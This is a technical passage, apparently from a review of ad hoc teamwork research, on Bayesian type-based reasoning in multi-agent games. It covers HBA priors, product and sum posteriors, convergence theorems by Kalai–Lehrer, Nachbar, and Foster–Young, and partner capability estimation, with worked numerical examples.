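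Re-estimating one type per step worked about as well as re-estimating all four, with about a quarter of the computation. Favouring the types whose estimates had been changing most, while occasionally trying the others, usually worked better than favouring the most probable types. When the agent favoured the most probable types, its belief often settled early and it then neglected the other types.

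Estimating parameters also conflicts with an assumption in Kalai and Lehrer's proof that predictions become correct. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, and each new parameter estimate in effect changes that set. Albrecht and Stone show that the guarantee can fail even if the agent keeps a full distribution over the parameter values.

### Partners with unknown abilities

A partner may leave a heavy object alone because it can't lift it or because it prefers to do something else. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen. A planner has to work out what a team with those abilities would do, because the list alone doesn't predict actions. In HBA's terms, a type would therefore be the list and the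 planner together.

This makes the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each list, impractical to compute. Tisnikar and colleagues replace it with simulation, using a method called *approximate Bayesian computation*:

1. Draw a list of abilities at random from the prior.
2. Plan the task for a team with those abilities, and record the sequence of states.
3. Compare this sequence with the one the real team produced, and keep the list if the two are similar enough.
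4. Repeat many times. The share of kept lists that include an ability is the estimated probability that the partner has it.

For example, if the agent keeps 40 lists and the partner can lift plates in six of them, the estimate is 0.15, so the agent treats the partner as unable to lift plates. It carries the lists over to the next task, even if that task is different, whereas a type for one game may be of no use in another.

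Tisnikar and colleagues first tried this in a simulated apartment, where a robot and a simulated human tidied up together. With 20 abilities, there were about a million possible lists, and the robot sampled 500 of them per task. After five tasks, its estimates were almost entirely right. The human could overrule the robot whenever their plans conflicted. At first the human corrected about 75 per cent of the robot's actions, but this fell to under 30 per cent with a fairly able human and under 5 per cent with a less able one.

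The method did less well in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with ten abilities. After five tasks with simulated partners, the robot misjudged 18 to 20 per cent of the abilities. It assigned fewer impossible actions, but the rate of corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. Several plans in this game are about equally good, so knowing what a partner can do doesn't reveal which plan it will follow.

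People vary even more. In 225 recorded games by 15 participants, the method rejected most of the sampled lists because the participants hadn't followed the planner's route. It got 46 to 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on the kind of partner. A second version generates up to 50 different routes for each list and keeps the list if any of them matches what the participant did. This lowered the error rates to 29, 39 and 27 per cent for the three kinds of partner.

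These improvements are large, but the starting point was poor. Two of the three kinds of partner lacked three of the ten abilities, so a robot that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong on 30 per cent of the abilities. The second version did only slightly better for those two, with errors of 29 and 27 per cent. On this evidence, simulation can replace the likelihood when partners plan as the software does, but it has yet to show much benefit with people.

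### Candidates that learn during play

A designer who can't say what a partner will do may still be able to guess which situations the partner treats as alike. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a candidate of this kind a *conceptual type*. The designer supplies a distance d between any two states and a radius r beyond which states count as unrelated. The similarity of two states is

g(s, s′) = max(0, 1 − d(s, s′) / r).

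To predict the partner's next action, the programme looks up what the partner did in similar states earlier in the game:

π_j(H^t, a_j) ∝ Σ_{τ: a_j^τ = a_j} f(t − τ) · g(s^t, s^τ).

The sum covers the past steps at which the partner took action a_j, and f can give recent steps more weight. If no earlier state was similar, every action gets the same probability. Suppose the partner went north in two earlier states, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the current state, and east in one with a similarity of 0.2. With equal time weights, the probability of going north is 1.3 / 1.5, or about 87 per cent.

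Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested four such types on an 8×8 foraging grid with one partner and five items. Each looked back nine steps and had its own rule for comparing states:

- The whole state must be identical.
- The partner's position and the remaining items must be the same.
- States are more alike the closer the partner's two positions are and the less the items have changed, with nearby items counting more.
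- The same as the previous rule, but the positions of all players count too.

HBA had only one of these types on its list at a time, and its partner was either one of the four hand-written foragers or one of two learning algorithms. The second rule gave good efficiency compared with an HBA agent that had the correct types, while the other three were less efficient. The agent completed about 86 per cent of games with each of the four rules. The exact match was probably less efficient because a whole state rarely recurs within nine steps when two players are moving. But the two more elaborate rules were also less efficient than the simple second rule, so a finer measure of similarity isn't necessarily better.

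In a larger test with three players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added the first and third conceptual types, one at a time, to the hand-written list. Neither improved efficiency significantly. The learning partners had come to behave much like two of the hand-written foragers, so the list already covered them. A conceptual type is more useful as a fallback when no other candidate fits.

### Ten ways to set the prior

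Before the partner's first move, the agent needs a probability for each candidate behaviour. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, the usual choice is to give every candidate the same probability. This seems harmless because a few observations can completely change the agent's belief.

Albrecht and colleagues used 78 repeated games to test whether it is harmless. These are all the structurally distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57.

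HBA received ten candidates from one of the three generators, always including the true type. It faced three kinds of opponent:

- **A random type** from the generator, for 100 rounds.
- **A fictitious player**, for 10,000 rounds. It assumes that HBA will choose each action as often as it has so far, and plays the best reply.
- **A conditioned fictitious player**, also for 10,000 rounds. It keeps separate counts for each combination of moves in the previous round.

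Each game ran ten times against each kind of opponent. For the two fictitious players, Albrecht and colleagues left out games in which one action is always better for the opponent, because the opponent would then choose that action whatever HBA did. That left 48 games.

They compared ten priors. The *Uniform* prior gives each candidate a probability of one tenth. The *Random* prior gives 0.0001 to each of five candidates picked at random and divides the rest equally among the other five. They used it as a control to check whether any gain comes just from concentrating belief on fewer candidates.

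Four *value priors* favour candidates that would lead to a good result. For each candidate θ, they take a score ψ(θ) over the first five rounds, assuming that HBA plays optimally against it, and set

P(θ) ∝ ψ(θ)^10.

The score is HBA's total payoff for the *Utility* prior, the other player's payoff for *Stackelberg*, the sum of the two for *Welfare*, and their product for *Fairness*. The tenth power greatly magnifies differences between scores. For example, if HBA could earn 20 against one candidate and 15 against another, the Utility prior gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

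The other four are *linear-programme priors*, one for each of the same scores. They try to limit the damage from a wrong guess. Let A(θ, θ′) be the loss in score if HBA plans against θ′ when the true type is θ. The prior comes from solving

minimise l, subject to Σ_{θ′} A(θ, θ′) · P(θ′) ≤ l for every θ,

where the probabilities must be positive and add up to 1. The solution makes the expected loss l as small as possible for the worst true type.

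In the foraging example, the robot loses 2 if it treats a joiner as a loner (it earns 1 instead of 3) and loses 1 if it treats a loner as a joiner. The linear programme gives the joiner a probability of two thirds, which limits the expected loss to two thirds whichever type the other agent is. A value prior based on the payoffs 3 and 1 would give the joiner a probability of more than 0.9999.

The limit of two thirds holds only if the robot draws one type at random from the prior and plans against that type alone. HBA weighs all the types together, so with a belief of two thirds in a joiner, it always walks to the large item and loses 1 if the partner is a loner. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be wrong for this reason, but consider the simplification reasonable in many cases.

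| Prior | Effect compared with the Uniform prior |
|---|---|
| Random | No consistent difference |
| Utility | Higher payoffs for HBA |
| Stackelberg | Higher payoffs for the other player, and a higher sum and product of payoffs |
| Welfare, Fairness | Like Stackelberg, but less consistent |
| Linear-programme versions | Similar to the value prior with the same score |

### Why the first moves matter

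HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. The prior still affected HBA's long-run payoffs, with every generator and against every kind of opponent. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to HBA's first few moves. Different priors can lead to different opening moves. The other player reacts to these moves, so the game may follow a different course even after HBA has identified that player's type.

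This can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose HBA looks two rounds ahead and has two candidates, a player that always cooperates and a trigger agent that defects forever after one defection. Cooperating and then defecting earns 8 against either. Defecting twice earns 10 against the unconditional cooperator but only 6 against the trigger agent. HBA therefore defects in the first round if it gives the trigger agent a probability below one half, and cooperates if that probability is above one half.

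Now suppose the true partner is the trigger agent. With a prior of 0.6 on that type, HBA keeps cooperating and earns 300 over 100 rounds. With a prior of 0.4, it defects in the first round and earns 5. The partner defects in the second round, which identifies it as the trigger agent, but HBA can earn only 1 in each of the 99 rounds after the first, for a total of 104.

Planning further ahead can reduce the effect of the prior if the damage is repairable. Suppose HBA defects first against tit-for-tat, then identifies its partner's strategy. If it plans only one round ahead, it keeps defecting, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. If it plans two rounds ahead, it cooperates, because payoffs of 0 then 5 are better than 1 then 1. This restores mutual cooperation, so HBA loses only a few points from the bad start.

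A deeper horizon can also enlarge the prior's effect. An HBA agent that looks one round ahead defects in the first round against both the unconditional cooperator and the trigger agent, whatever its prior, because the two candidates act alike in that round. They differ only from the second round on, so the prior starts to influence the opening move when HBA looks two rounds ahead. Albrecht and colleagues found both effects in all the settings they tested. Looking far enough ahead to repair every bad start would solve the problem, but the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon.

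The same mechanism explains why the Utility prior helped HBA even though it didn't affect which opponent HBA faced. Under this prior, HBA starts by playing as if it faced a type that would earn it a high payoff. If it does face such a type, its plan works. If not, HBA soon finds out and adapts, usually with little loss of payoff. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to the principle of optimism under uncertainty, by which a learning agent treats whatever it hasn't tried as promising.

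They conclude that software could set the prior automatically. The study supports this for small games in which the true type is on the list, though it compares the priors by how often each significantly beat the Uniform prior, not by how much. The trigger agent also shows that optimism can do a lot of harm when a first mistake is permanent, and a linear-programme prior seems more prudent there.

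None of the ten priors uses information about how common each behaviour is. The study had no such information because the generators produced the random opponents. A care home might have records of how its residents usually do a task, and those frequencies would be a better starting point than any prior computed from payoffs alone.

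## Updating the belief when each agent keeps one behaviour

HBA applies Bayes' rule to everything it has seen a player do. After history H^t, the probability that player j has type θ_j is

Pr_j(θ_j | H^t) = L(H^t | θ_j) · P_j(θ_j) / Σ_{θ'_j} L(H^t | θ'_j) · P_j(θ'_j).

P_j is the prior, and the sum runs over all the hypothesised types for that player. L is the likelihood, a measure of how well a type fits the history. If the player keeps one type for the whole game, the natural choice is to multiply the probabilities that the type gave to the player's actual moves:

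L(H^t | θ_j) = Π_{τ=0}^{t−1} π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ_j).

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the resulting belief the *product posterior*. The full probability of a history also includes factors for the ad hoc agent's own moves and the changes of state, but these are the same under every candidate, so they cancel out.

With several other players, HBA keeps a separate belief about each one and multiplies these beliefs to get the probability of a combination of types. This assumes that the types are independent. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the players' behaviour can still be connected, because a type's actions can depend on anything in the history, including the other players' moves.

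Suppose type 1 plays action A with probability 0.9, type 2 plays it with probability 0.5, and both play B the rest of the time. The agent starts with equal belief in each type and sees A, A, B, A.

| Actions so far | Likelihood, type 1 | Likelihood, type 2 | Belief in type 1 | Predicted chance that the next action is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
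| A, A | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| A, A, B | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| A, A, B, A | 0.0729 | 0.0625 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The prediction in the last column is the average of the two types' predictions, weighted by the belief. A single B cuts the belief in type 1 by almost half, because type 2 is five times as likely to play B. After four rounds, the agent knows little more about the other agent's type than it did at the start.

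### How fast the evidence adds up

The speed of learning is easiest to see in the logarithm of the odds. After t rounds, the log odds of type 1 against type 2 are

ln [P(θ_1) / P(θ_2)] + Σ_τ ln [π(a^τ, θ_1) / π(a^τ, θ_2)],

so each action adds a fixed amount to the total. An A adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and a B subtracts 1.61. If type 1 is the true one, A comes up nine times in ten, and the average gain per round is

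0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37.

Reaching odds of 99 to 1, or log odds of 4.6, takes about 12 or 13 rounds at this rate. A particular game can be much faster or slower, because eight As in a row are enough but each B undoes nearly three As. If type 2 is the true type, the average gain in its favour is 0.51 per round, and reaching the same odds takes about nine rounds.

Statisticians call this average gain the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two types' predictions. It also determines how long a bad prior delays learning. An agent that starts with a belief of only 0.01 in type 1 needs an extra 12 or 13 rounds to reach even odds, after which it continues as before. A low prior therefore only delays learning, but a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the player does.

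The gain can be tiny when two types are alike, as with the two loners that wander 10 and 11 per cent of the time. If the agent sees only whether its partner wanders, and the partner is the 10 per cent loner, the average gain is about 0.0005 per round. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take almost 9,000 rounds, though the delay would do little harm.

### When the predictions become correct

Theorem 1 of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2014 paper gives conditions under which the agent's predictions come right in the long run. It has three conditions:

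- The type distribution Δ is pure, so each player keeps one type.
- The true types are among the hypothesised types.
- The prior gives every hypothesised type a positive probability.

Let H^∞ be an infinite continuation of the game. Write P_Δ(H^τ, H^∞) for the true probability that play follows it after time τ, and P_HBA(H^τ, H^∞) for the probability that the agent gives it. Then for any ε > 0 there is a time t such that, at every later time τ,

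P_HBA(H^τ, H^∞) · (1 − ε) ≤ P_Δ(H^τ, H^∞) ≤ P_HBA(H^τ, H^∞) · (1 + ε)

for every continuation that has a positive true probability. In words: from some point on, the agent's probabilities for the rest of the game are as close to the true ones as anyone cares to ask. When a player randomises for ever, any single infinite continuation usually has probability zero. It is then better to think of events, such as "the partner defects within the next ten rounds".

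The reason lies in a simple inequality. The probability that the agent gives to a player's moves is an average over all the candidates, and the true type is one of them, so

Σ_θ P(θ) · L(H^t | θ) ≥ P(θ_true) · L(H^t | θ_true).

If the true type has a prior of 0.1, the probability the agent assigns to what it has seen is always at least a tenth of the true probability. Persistently bad predictions would push it below that limit, so the agent's predictions cannot stay bad indefinitely.

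Albrecht and colleagues leave error bounds for a finite number of rounds to future work, but the inequality gives one in a simple case. Suppose the true type never randomises and is one of ten equally weighted candidates. The probability the agent assigns to the partner's whole sequence of moves then can't drop below 0.1. Each time the agent gives the partner's actual move a probability of one half or less, that figure at least halves, so this can happen at most three times in the entire game. With 1,000 candidates, it can happen at most nine times. A long list therefore takes a lot of computation but adds few mistakes, provided the true type is on it.

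### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Theorem 1 extends a result from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). That result covers infinitely repeated games between Bayesian players and requires their beliefs to satisfy *absolute continuity*, meaning that any event with a positive true probability must also have a positive probability under the player's belief. The three conditions of Theorem 1 guarantee this because the true types are on the list and always keep some weight.

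Absolute continuity covers events in the infinite future as well as finite sequences of moves. Suppose a partner plays A with a fixed probability of 0.3, and the agent spreads its prior smoothly over all values from 0 to 1. This belief gives every finite sequence a positive probability. But the long-run share of A will be exactly 0.3 with probability 1, and the agent's belief gives that event probability zero, so absolute continuity fails. The agent's predicted probability of A on the next move still approaches 0.3, but the agent loses the stronger guarantee about the whole future. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) uses such beliefs as an example of learning to predict one step at a time.

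Kalai and Lehrer's players interact only with one another, not with a changing environment. To cover games with states, Albrecht and colleagues treat the environment as an additional player called *nature*. Nature's possible actions are the states of the original game, and it picks each one with the probability given by the transition function T. On the foraging grid, for example, one action would be "robot in this square, partner in that one, two items left". Nature always receives a payoff of zero.

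The original players see the current state before they move, so in the new game each of them learns nature's next action at the start of the round. They can then choose as they did in the original game. They already know T, so they don't need to learn how nature behaves. The new game has only one state, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to it.

### Predicting play without knowing the type

Knowing every player's type is enough to predict play correctly, but an agent can also do so without knowing the types. Albrecht and colleagues show this with a partner that is one of two types. Both types cooperate if the agent cooperated in the previous round. If it defected, then with probability λ they punish it by defecting for the rest of the game. The types differ only in λ, which is 0.1 for the patient type and 0.5 for the touchy one.

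If the agent never defects, both types cooperate in every round, so its belief in each stays at 0.5 and it predicts every move correctly. If the agent defects once and the punishment begins, its belief in the touchy type rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The belief stays there because both types then defect whatever happens. The agent again predicts every move correctly, but it never becomes certain of the type.

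The theorem concerns the course the game actually takes. An agent can predict that course correctly and still be wrong about what its partner would have done after a different move. Here, the cooperating agent doesn't know whether the partner would punish a defection one time in ten or one time in two. Not knowing can lower its payoff if the answer would have changed its plan.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that HBA will come to make correct predictions, but not that it will know the players' types. In their first paper on HBA, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy took the theorem to imply that HBA knows the types after some time, and used this to argue that it would be optimally efficient against a broad class of learning players. They drew the distinction themselves a year later.

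The theorem no longer holds if a player changes type during the game, because the product can rule out a type for good.

### When every player runs HBA

The same early paper shows that when HBA controls all the players, play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the type distribution is pure, each agent's list includes the true types of the others, and every agent can plan exactly. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that this result is not directly relevant to ad hoc coordination. They include it because researchers commonly want a learning algorithm to converge when it plays against copies of itself.

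The result follows from the second half of Kalai and Lehrer's work. Players who predict one another correctly and best-respond to their predictions are already close to an equilibrium. They may still fall short of one because they may hold false beliefs about situations that never arise. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct an equilibrium that leads to nearly the same course of play. They change the strategies only in situations that the game never reaches, to match the players' beliefs about those situations.

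The condition on the lists is hard to meet because the partner's true type is now an HBA agent with its own list and prior. The robot needs a candidate that describes this agent, and the partner needs one that describes the robot, which brings back the regress that Harsanyi set out to avoid. A list of joiners and loners does not meet the condition, because neither type keeps a belief or uses one to plan.

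### The conflict between predicting and best-responding

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that longer lists alone do not resolve the difficulty. In many repeated games, if both players best-respond to beliefs that allow for a suitably wide range of strategies, each will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

An example from Nachbar's 1996 version uses *matching pennies*, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each player believes the other follows one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round. If either player did follow one of these strategies, the other would soon predict it. But none of the three is a best response to this belief, because a player does better with a strategy that reacts to the opponent's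 first move and exploits it.

Suppose both players do this in the most obvious way. From round two, the first player always copies the second's opening move, and the second always plays the opposite of the first's opening move. Neither changes its move again, so one of them loses every round. The loser has seen its opponent change its move once, which rules out both candidates that always play the same move. It concludes that its opponent is a fair coin, against which no move is better than any other, and keeps losing.

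HBA would escape this trap because it chooses at random between equally good actions. The losing agent would start to toss a coin, its opponent would also come to believe it was facing a fair coin, and both would reach the equilibrium. This works only if the candidate coin is exactly fair. If the list instead had a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the losing agent would calculate a slight advantage for one move and play it for ever.

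Nachbar's later paper, published in 2005, puts the conflict in general terms. It covers infinitely repeated games in which two players observe each other's actions and discount later payoffs. Three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Learnability.** Each player would come to predict any strategy on its list if the other player used it.
- **Consistency.** For each player, the other's list contains a best response to that player's own belief, or one as close to best as desired.
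- **Diversity.** Roughly, if one player's list contains a deterministic programme, the other's contains the same programme with its moves relabelled. For every candidate that randomises, there is also a deterministic version that sticks to moves the original makes reasonably often.

In the proof, each strategy has an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy is one that beats it in every round. By the diversity condition, the evil twin is on the player's list. By learnability, the player would come to predict it and then see that its own strategy was losing, so that strategy can't have been a best response to the list. A random strategy can't be a best response either, because each deterministic strategy made up of moves it might choose would then also be a best response, and these have evil twins as well.

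The result also requires the game to meet one of two conditions. It holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither player has a *weakly dominant* action, one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. It holds for any degree of patience if the payoff that each player can guarantee with a single fixed action is lower than its *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a player who best-responds. In matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a fixed action guarantees −1 and the minmax payoff is 0.

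The repeated choice between the large and the small item meets only the first condition. Neither item is always the better choice, but a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by taking the small one. Nachbar's result does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection is dominant in a single round.

Any list defined by a limit on complexity, such as all programmes that remember the last three moves, satisfies the diversity condition. The best response to a learnable list of this kind must therefore exceed the limit. HBA, for example, exceeds it because it has to run every candidate on its list and then plan against them. Nachbar compares this to a situation in which each player is sure of being more sophisticated than the other.

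Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. For play to converge to equilibrium, players must be able to learn optimal strategies, but not every strategy on the list. With this weaker requirement, learning and best-responding are compatible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games. This is encouraging for two HBA agents with a common interest, but each agent's list would still have to allow for how the other will actually play.

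### Rational opponents with private payoffs

Nachbar's argument concerns what players consider possible. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012; first published in 2001) shows that in some games no learning rule based on observed actions, Bayesian or not, avoids the conflict.

This example also starts from matching pennies, but replaces the money with small prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize. Suppose first that both players care only about the next round.

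1. If one player is going to show heads for certain, a good predictor on the other side will expect it and choose its own best reply for certain.
2. One of the two then wants to change its move, so both predictions cannot be right. At least one player must therefore be randomising.
3. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to it. If it expects heads with probability 0.127, say, its values for the four prizes must satisfy one particular equation.
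4. The history so far allows only finitely many predictions, while the values come from a continuous range. The probability that they satisfy the equation is zero.

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument for short-sighted players in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, which is harder because such players might settle into predictable patterns without randomising.

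Their theorem concerns a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff. The players know this distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They discount the future and are perfectly rational. If the changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never comes close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its next-round forecasts goes to zero, so a few isolated mistakes do not count as a failure to learn.

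The players' average behaviour may still look like an equilibrium to an outsider. For example, when two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, their frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium values, even though the players are not randomising and keep mispredicting each other's next move.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds in these games. If both players' beliefs satisfied absolute continuity, both would learn to predict, so by Foster and Young's result at least one player's beliefs must violate it. Theorem 1 also holds, because it requires only the ad hoc agent to have a correct list. The other player need not predict anything or best-respond to anyone, so a copycat or a tit-for-tat player can be on the list.

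A perfectly rational stranger with private payoffs is a harder case. If an HBA agent with unlimited planning meets one in a game of the kind Foster and Young describe, then for almost all payoffs, either HBA's list omits the stranger's true behaviour or the stranger never learns to predict HBA.

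## Updating the belief when behaviour changes during play

Suppose a partner has two possible types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, and its type is redrawn with equal odds before every round. Under the product posterior, a type's probability falls to zero the first time the partner plays the other action. Once the partner has played both actions, both types have probability zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. This happens within five rounds in 94 per cent of games. Albrecht and colleagues use the example to show that the product posterior can fail when the type distribution is mixed.

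A small probability of a slip prevents the division by zero, but the belief is still badly wrong. If each type plays the other action 1 per cent of the time, every A multiplies the odds of the always-A type by 99 and every B divides them by 99. After 51 As and 49 Bs, the agent is 99.99 per cent sure that its partner always plays A. It predicts another A with a probability of almost 0.99, when the real chance is one half. The error arises because the product measures how well a single type explains the whole history, and no single type explains this one.

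A designer could avoid the problem by writing one complex type that contains the simple ones and the rule for switching between them. The product posterior can handle such a type, but the designer has to know the rule. For their experiment with human players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead listed several simple types and had HBA account for switches between them.

### Adding the probabilities

The *sum posterior* replaces the product in the likelihood with a sum:

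L(H^t | θ_j) = Σ_{τ=0}^{t−1} π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ_j).

The rest of Bayes' rule stays the same. In the earlier example, type 1 plays A with probability 0.9, type 2 plays it with probability 0.5, and the observed actions are A, A, B, A. Type 1 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.8, and type 2 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. With equal priors, the belief in type 1 is 2.8 / 4.8, or 0.58, compared with 0.54 under the product. An action that has low probability under a type now adds little to that type's score but can't lower it.

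In the always-A, always-B game, each type's score is the number of rounds in which it was the true one, so the belief approaches one half for each. This is correct by Albrecht and colleagues' definition, which requires the belief to give each type the same probability as Δ does. The belief estimates how often each type comes up, not which type produced the latest action. The agent needs that frequency to predict the next round if chance is about to draw again.

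The sum has a serious drawback when the partner keeps one type. If type 1 is always the true one, its score grows by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per round on average, while type 2's score grows by 0.5. The belief in type 1 therefore levels off at 0.82 / 1.32, or about 0.62, and the agent predicts A with a probability of about 0.75 instead of 0.9. If type 2 is always the true one, both scores grow by 0.5 per round on average and the belief ends up at one half. For any mixture of the two types, the long-run belief in type 1 lies between 0.50 and 0.62.

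Albrecht and colleagues give a simpler counterexample. One candidate always plays A, the other plays A with probability 0.5, and the partner is always the first candidate. Each A adds 1 to the first candidate's score and 0.5 to the second's, so the beliefs settle at 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities instead would have identified the partner correctly, because each A halves the second candidate's likelihood.

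### Overlap and stochasticity

Two features of the candidates cause these errors: they take the same actions, and they randomise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measure each of them with a number between 0 and 1. The *average overlap* is

AO_j(H^t) = (1/t) Σ_τ [at least two types give a_j^τ a positive probability] · (1/|Θ_j|) Σ_θ π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ),

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and |Θ_j| is the number of candidates. An action that only one type could have produced adds nothing. The *average stochasticity* is

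AS_j(H^t) = (1/t) Σ_τ (1/|Θ_j|) Σ_θ (1 − π_j(H^τ, â, θ)) / (1 − 1/|A_j|),

where â is the action that type θ considers most probable and |A_j| is the number of actions. A deterministic type contributes 0, and a type that gives every action the same probability contributes 1. In the counterexample, the overlap is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 and the stochasticity is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

Theorem 2 states that the sum posterior converges to Δ, whether Δ is pure or mixed, if both quantities go to zero for every other player as the game goes on. The proof compares how fast the scores grow.

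1. After a given history, the partner plays action a with probability F(a) = Σ_θ' Δ(θ') · π(a, θ').
2. The score of type θ therefore grows by Σ_a F(a) · π(a, θ) on average. Over a long game, the ratio between two scores approaches the ratio between their growth rates.
3. With no overlap, any action that θ might take has probability zero under every other type. The growth rate shrinks to Δ(θ) · Σ_a π(a, θ)².
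4. With no stochasticity, θ gives one action a probability of 1, so the sum of squares is 1 and the growth rate is Δ(θ). These rates add up to 1 over all types, so the belief in θ is Δ(θ).

Only the long-run averages have to reach zero, so the candidates may randomise and agree early on. Many learning algorithms do this, because they explore at first and then settle on the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the theorem with a random game of 100 states and ten actions, in which the partner's three possible types are all learners of this kind. The learners pick a random action 70 per cent of the time up to step 1,000, then less and less often until they stop exploring at step 2,000.

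Leaving near-duplicates off the list helps keep the overlap low, but very different candidates can still overlap. Tit-for-tat and a player that always cooperates make the same moves as long as the agent cooperates, and when one item is left on the foraging grid, most foragers walk towards it. In such games, the overlap depends on what the agent does as well as on the list.

### The limit when candidates overlap

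The growth rates also give the limit when the conditions of Theorem 2 fail. The results in the rest of this discussion of the sum are derivations from those rates, not theorems in the papers. Take types that ignore the history, and define the similarity of two types as

S(θ, θ') = Σ_a π(a, θ) · π(a, θ').

The score of type θ then grows at the rate Σ_θ' S(θ, θ') · Δ(θ'), so each type's appearances add to the score in proportion to that type's similarity to θ. For types 1 and 2, which play A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity of type 1 to itself is 0.82, while the similarity of type 2 to itself and the similarity between the two types are both 0.5. If each type is the true one half the time, the scores grow at rates of 0.66 and 0.5, and the belief in type 1 settles at 0.57.

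Since the similarities are known in advance, the agent can undo the mixing. It divides each score by the number of rounds and solves for the weights w:

Σ_θ' S(θ, θ') · w(θ') = L(H^t | θ) / t.

After A, A, B, A, the average scores are 0.7 and 0.5, which gives

0.82 w_1 + 0.5 w_2 = 0.7
0.5 w_1 + 0.5 w_2 = 0.5.

The solution is w_1 = 0.625 and w_2 = 0.375. With these weights, the predicted chance of an A is 0.75, equal to the share of As so far. If type 1 is always the true type, the average scores approach 0.82 and 0.5, and the weights approach 1 and 0.

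Early estimates can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Four As in a row, for example, give type 1 a weight of 1.25, which the agent has to cut to 1. A more basic limit is that the agent can only tell the types apart if no type's action probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. A third type that plays A with probability 0.7 would look the same as an even mix of the first two. With only two actions, the equations can never separate more than two types that ignore the history. Types that react to the history are often easier to separate, because the differences between them change with the situation. For these types, the agent would recompute the similarities every round and average them.

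### A prior that never fades

Under the product posterior, a low prior only delays learning. Under the sum posterior, scores grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, so the ratio between two scores settles at a constant. The prior still multiplies that constant, so it affects the belief however long play continues.

Suppose the agent's prior is 0.9 and 0.1 for the partner that is always-A in half the rounds and always-B in the other half. After 1,000 rounds, each type's score is about 500. Weighting these equal scores by the prior leaves the belief at 0.9 and 0.1. Overlap and stochasticity are both zero, so all the stated conditions of Theorem 2 hold, but its conclusion is false. The theorem also needs a uniform prior, because the last step of its proof leaves the prior out. Albrecht and colleagues do assume uniform priors in their examples. With a pure distribution, any positive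 prior is enough, since the scores of the false types stop growing.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the value priors with the product posterior. Combining such a prior with the sum posterior instead would let its bias distort every later prediction.

A simple repair is to count the prior as a number c of imaginary rounds:

Pr(θ | H^t) = (c · P(θ) + L(H^t | θ)) / (c + Σ_θ' L(H^t | θ')).

With c = 10 and the prior of 0.9 and 0.1, the belief in always-A falls to 0.54 after 100 evenly divided rounds.

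### Giving recent actions more weight

The plain sum is slow to notice a partner that keeps one type for a while and then changes. If an always-A partner turns into an always-B partner after 20 rounds, it takes another 20 rounds for the two beliefs to become equal. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first proposed the sum in a more general form, the *temporally reweighted posterior*, which lets older actions count for less:

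L(H^t | θ_j) = Σ_{τ=0}^{t−1} f(t − τ) · π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ_j).

The time weight f can be any function that is never negative and never increases with age. Theirs is

f(ξ) = max(0, a − b(ξ − 1)^c),

where ξ is 1 for the latest action, 2 for the one before it, and so on. The parameter a is the weight of the latest action, while b and c determine how soon and how abruptly the weight falls. In the foraging tests, they were 10, 0.01 and 3. The latest action then has a weight of 10, the fifth-latest 9.36 and the tenth-latest 2.71, and anything older has none. With these values, an always-B partner that used to be always-A has the larger share of the belief after five Bs. For the human players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy raised b to 0.05, which shortens the memory to six actions.

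They also made the change because a candidate may describe a partner well in one part of the grid and badly elsewhere. The product can rule out such a candidate as soon as the partner leaves that part, even though it may be the best description available when the partner returns.

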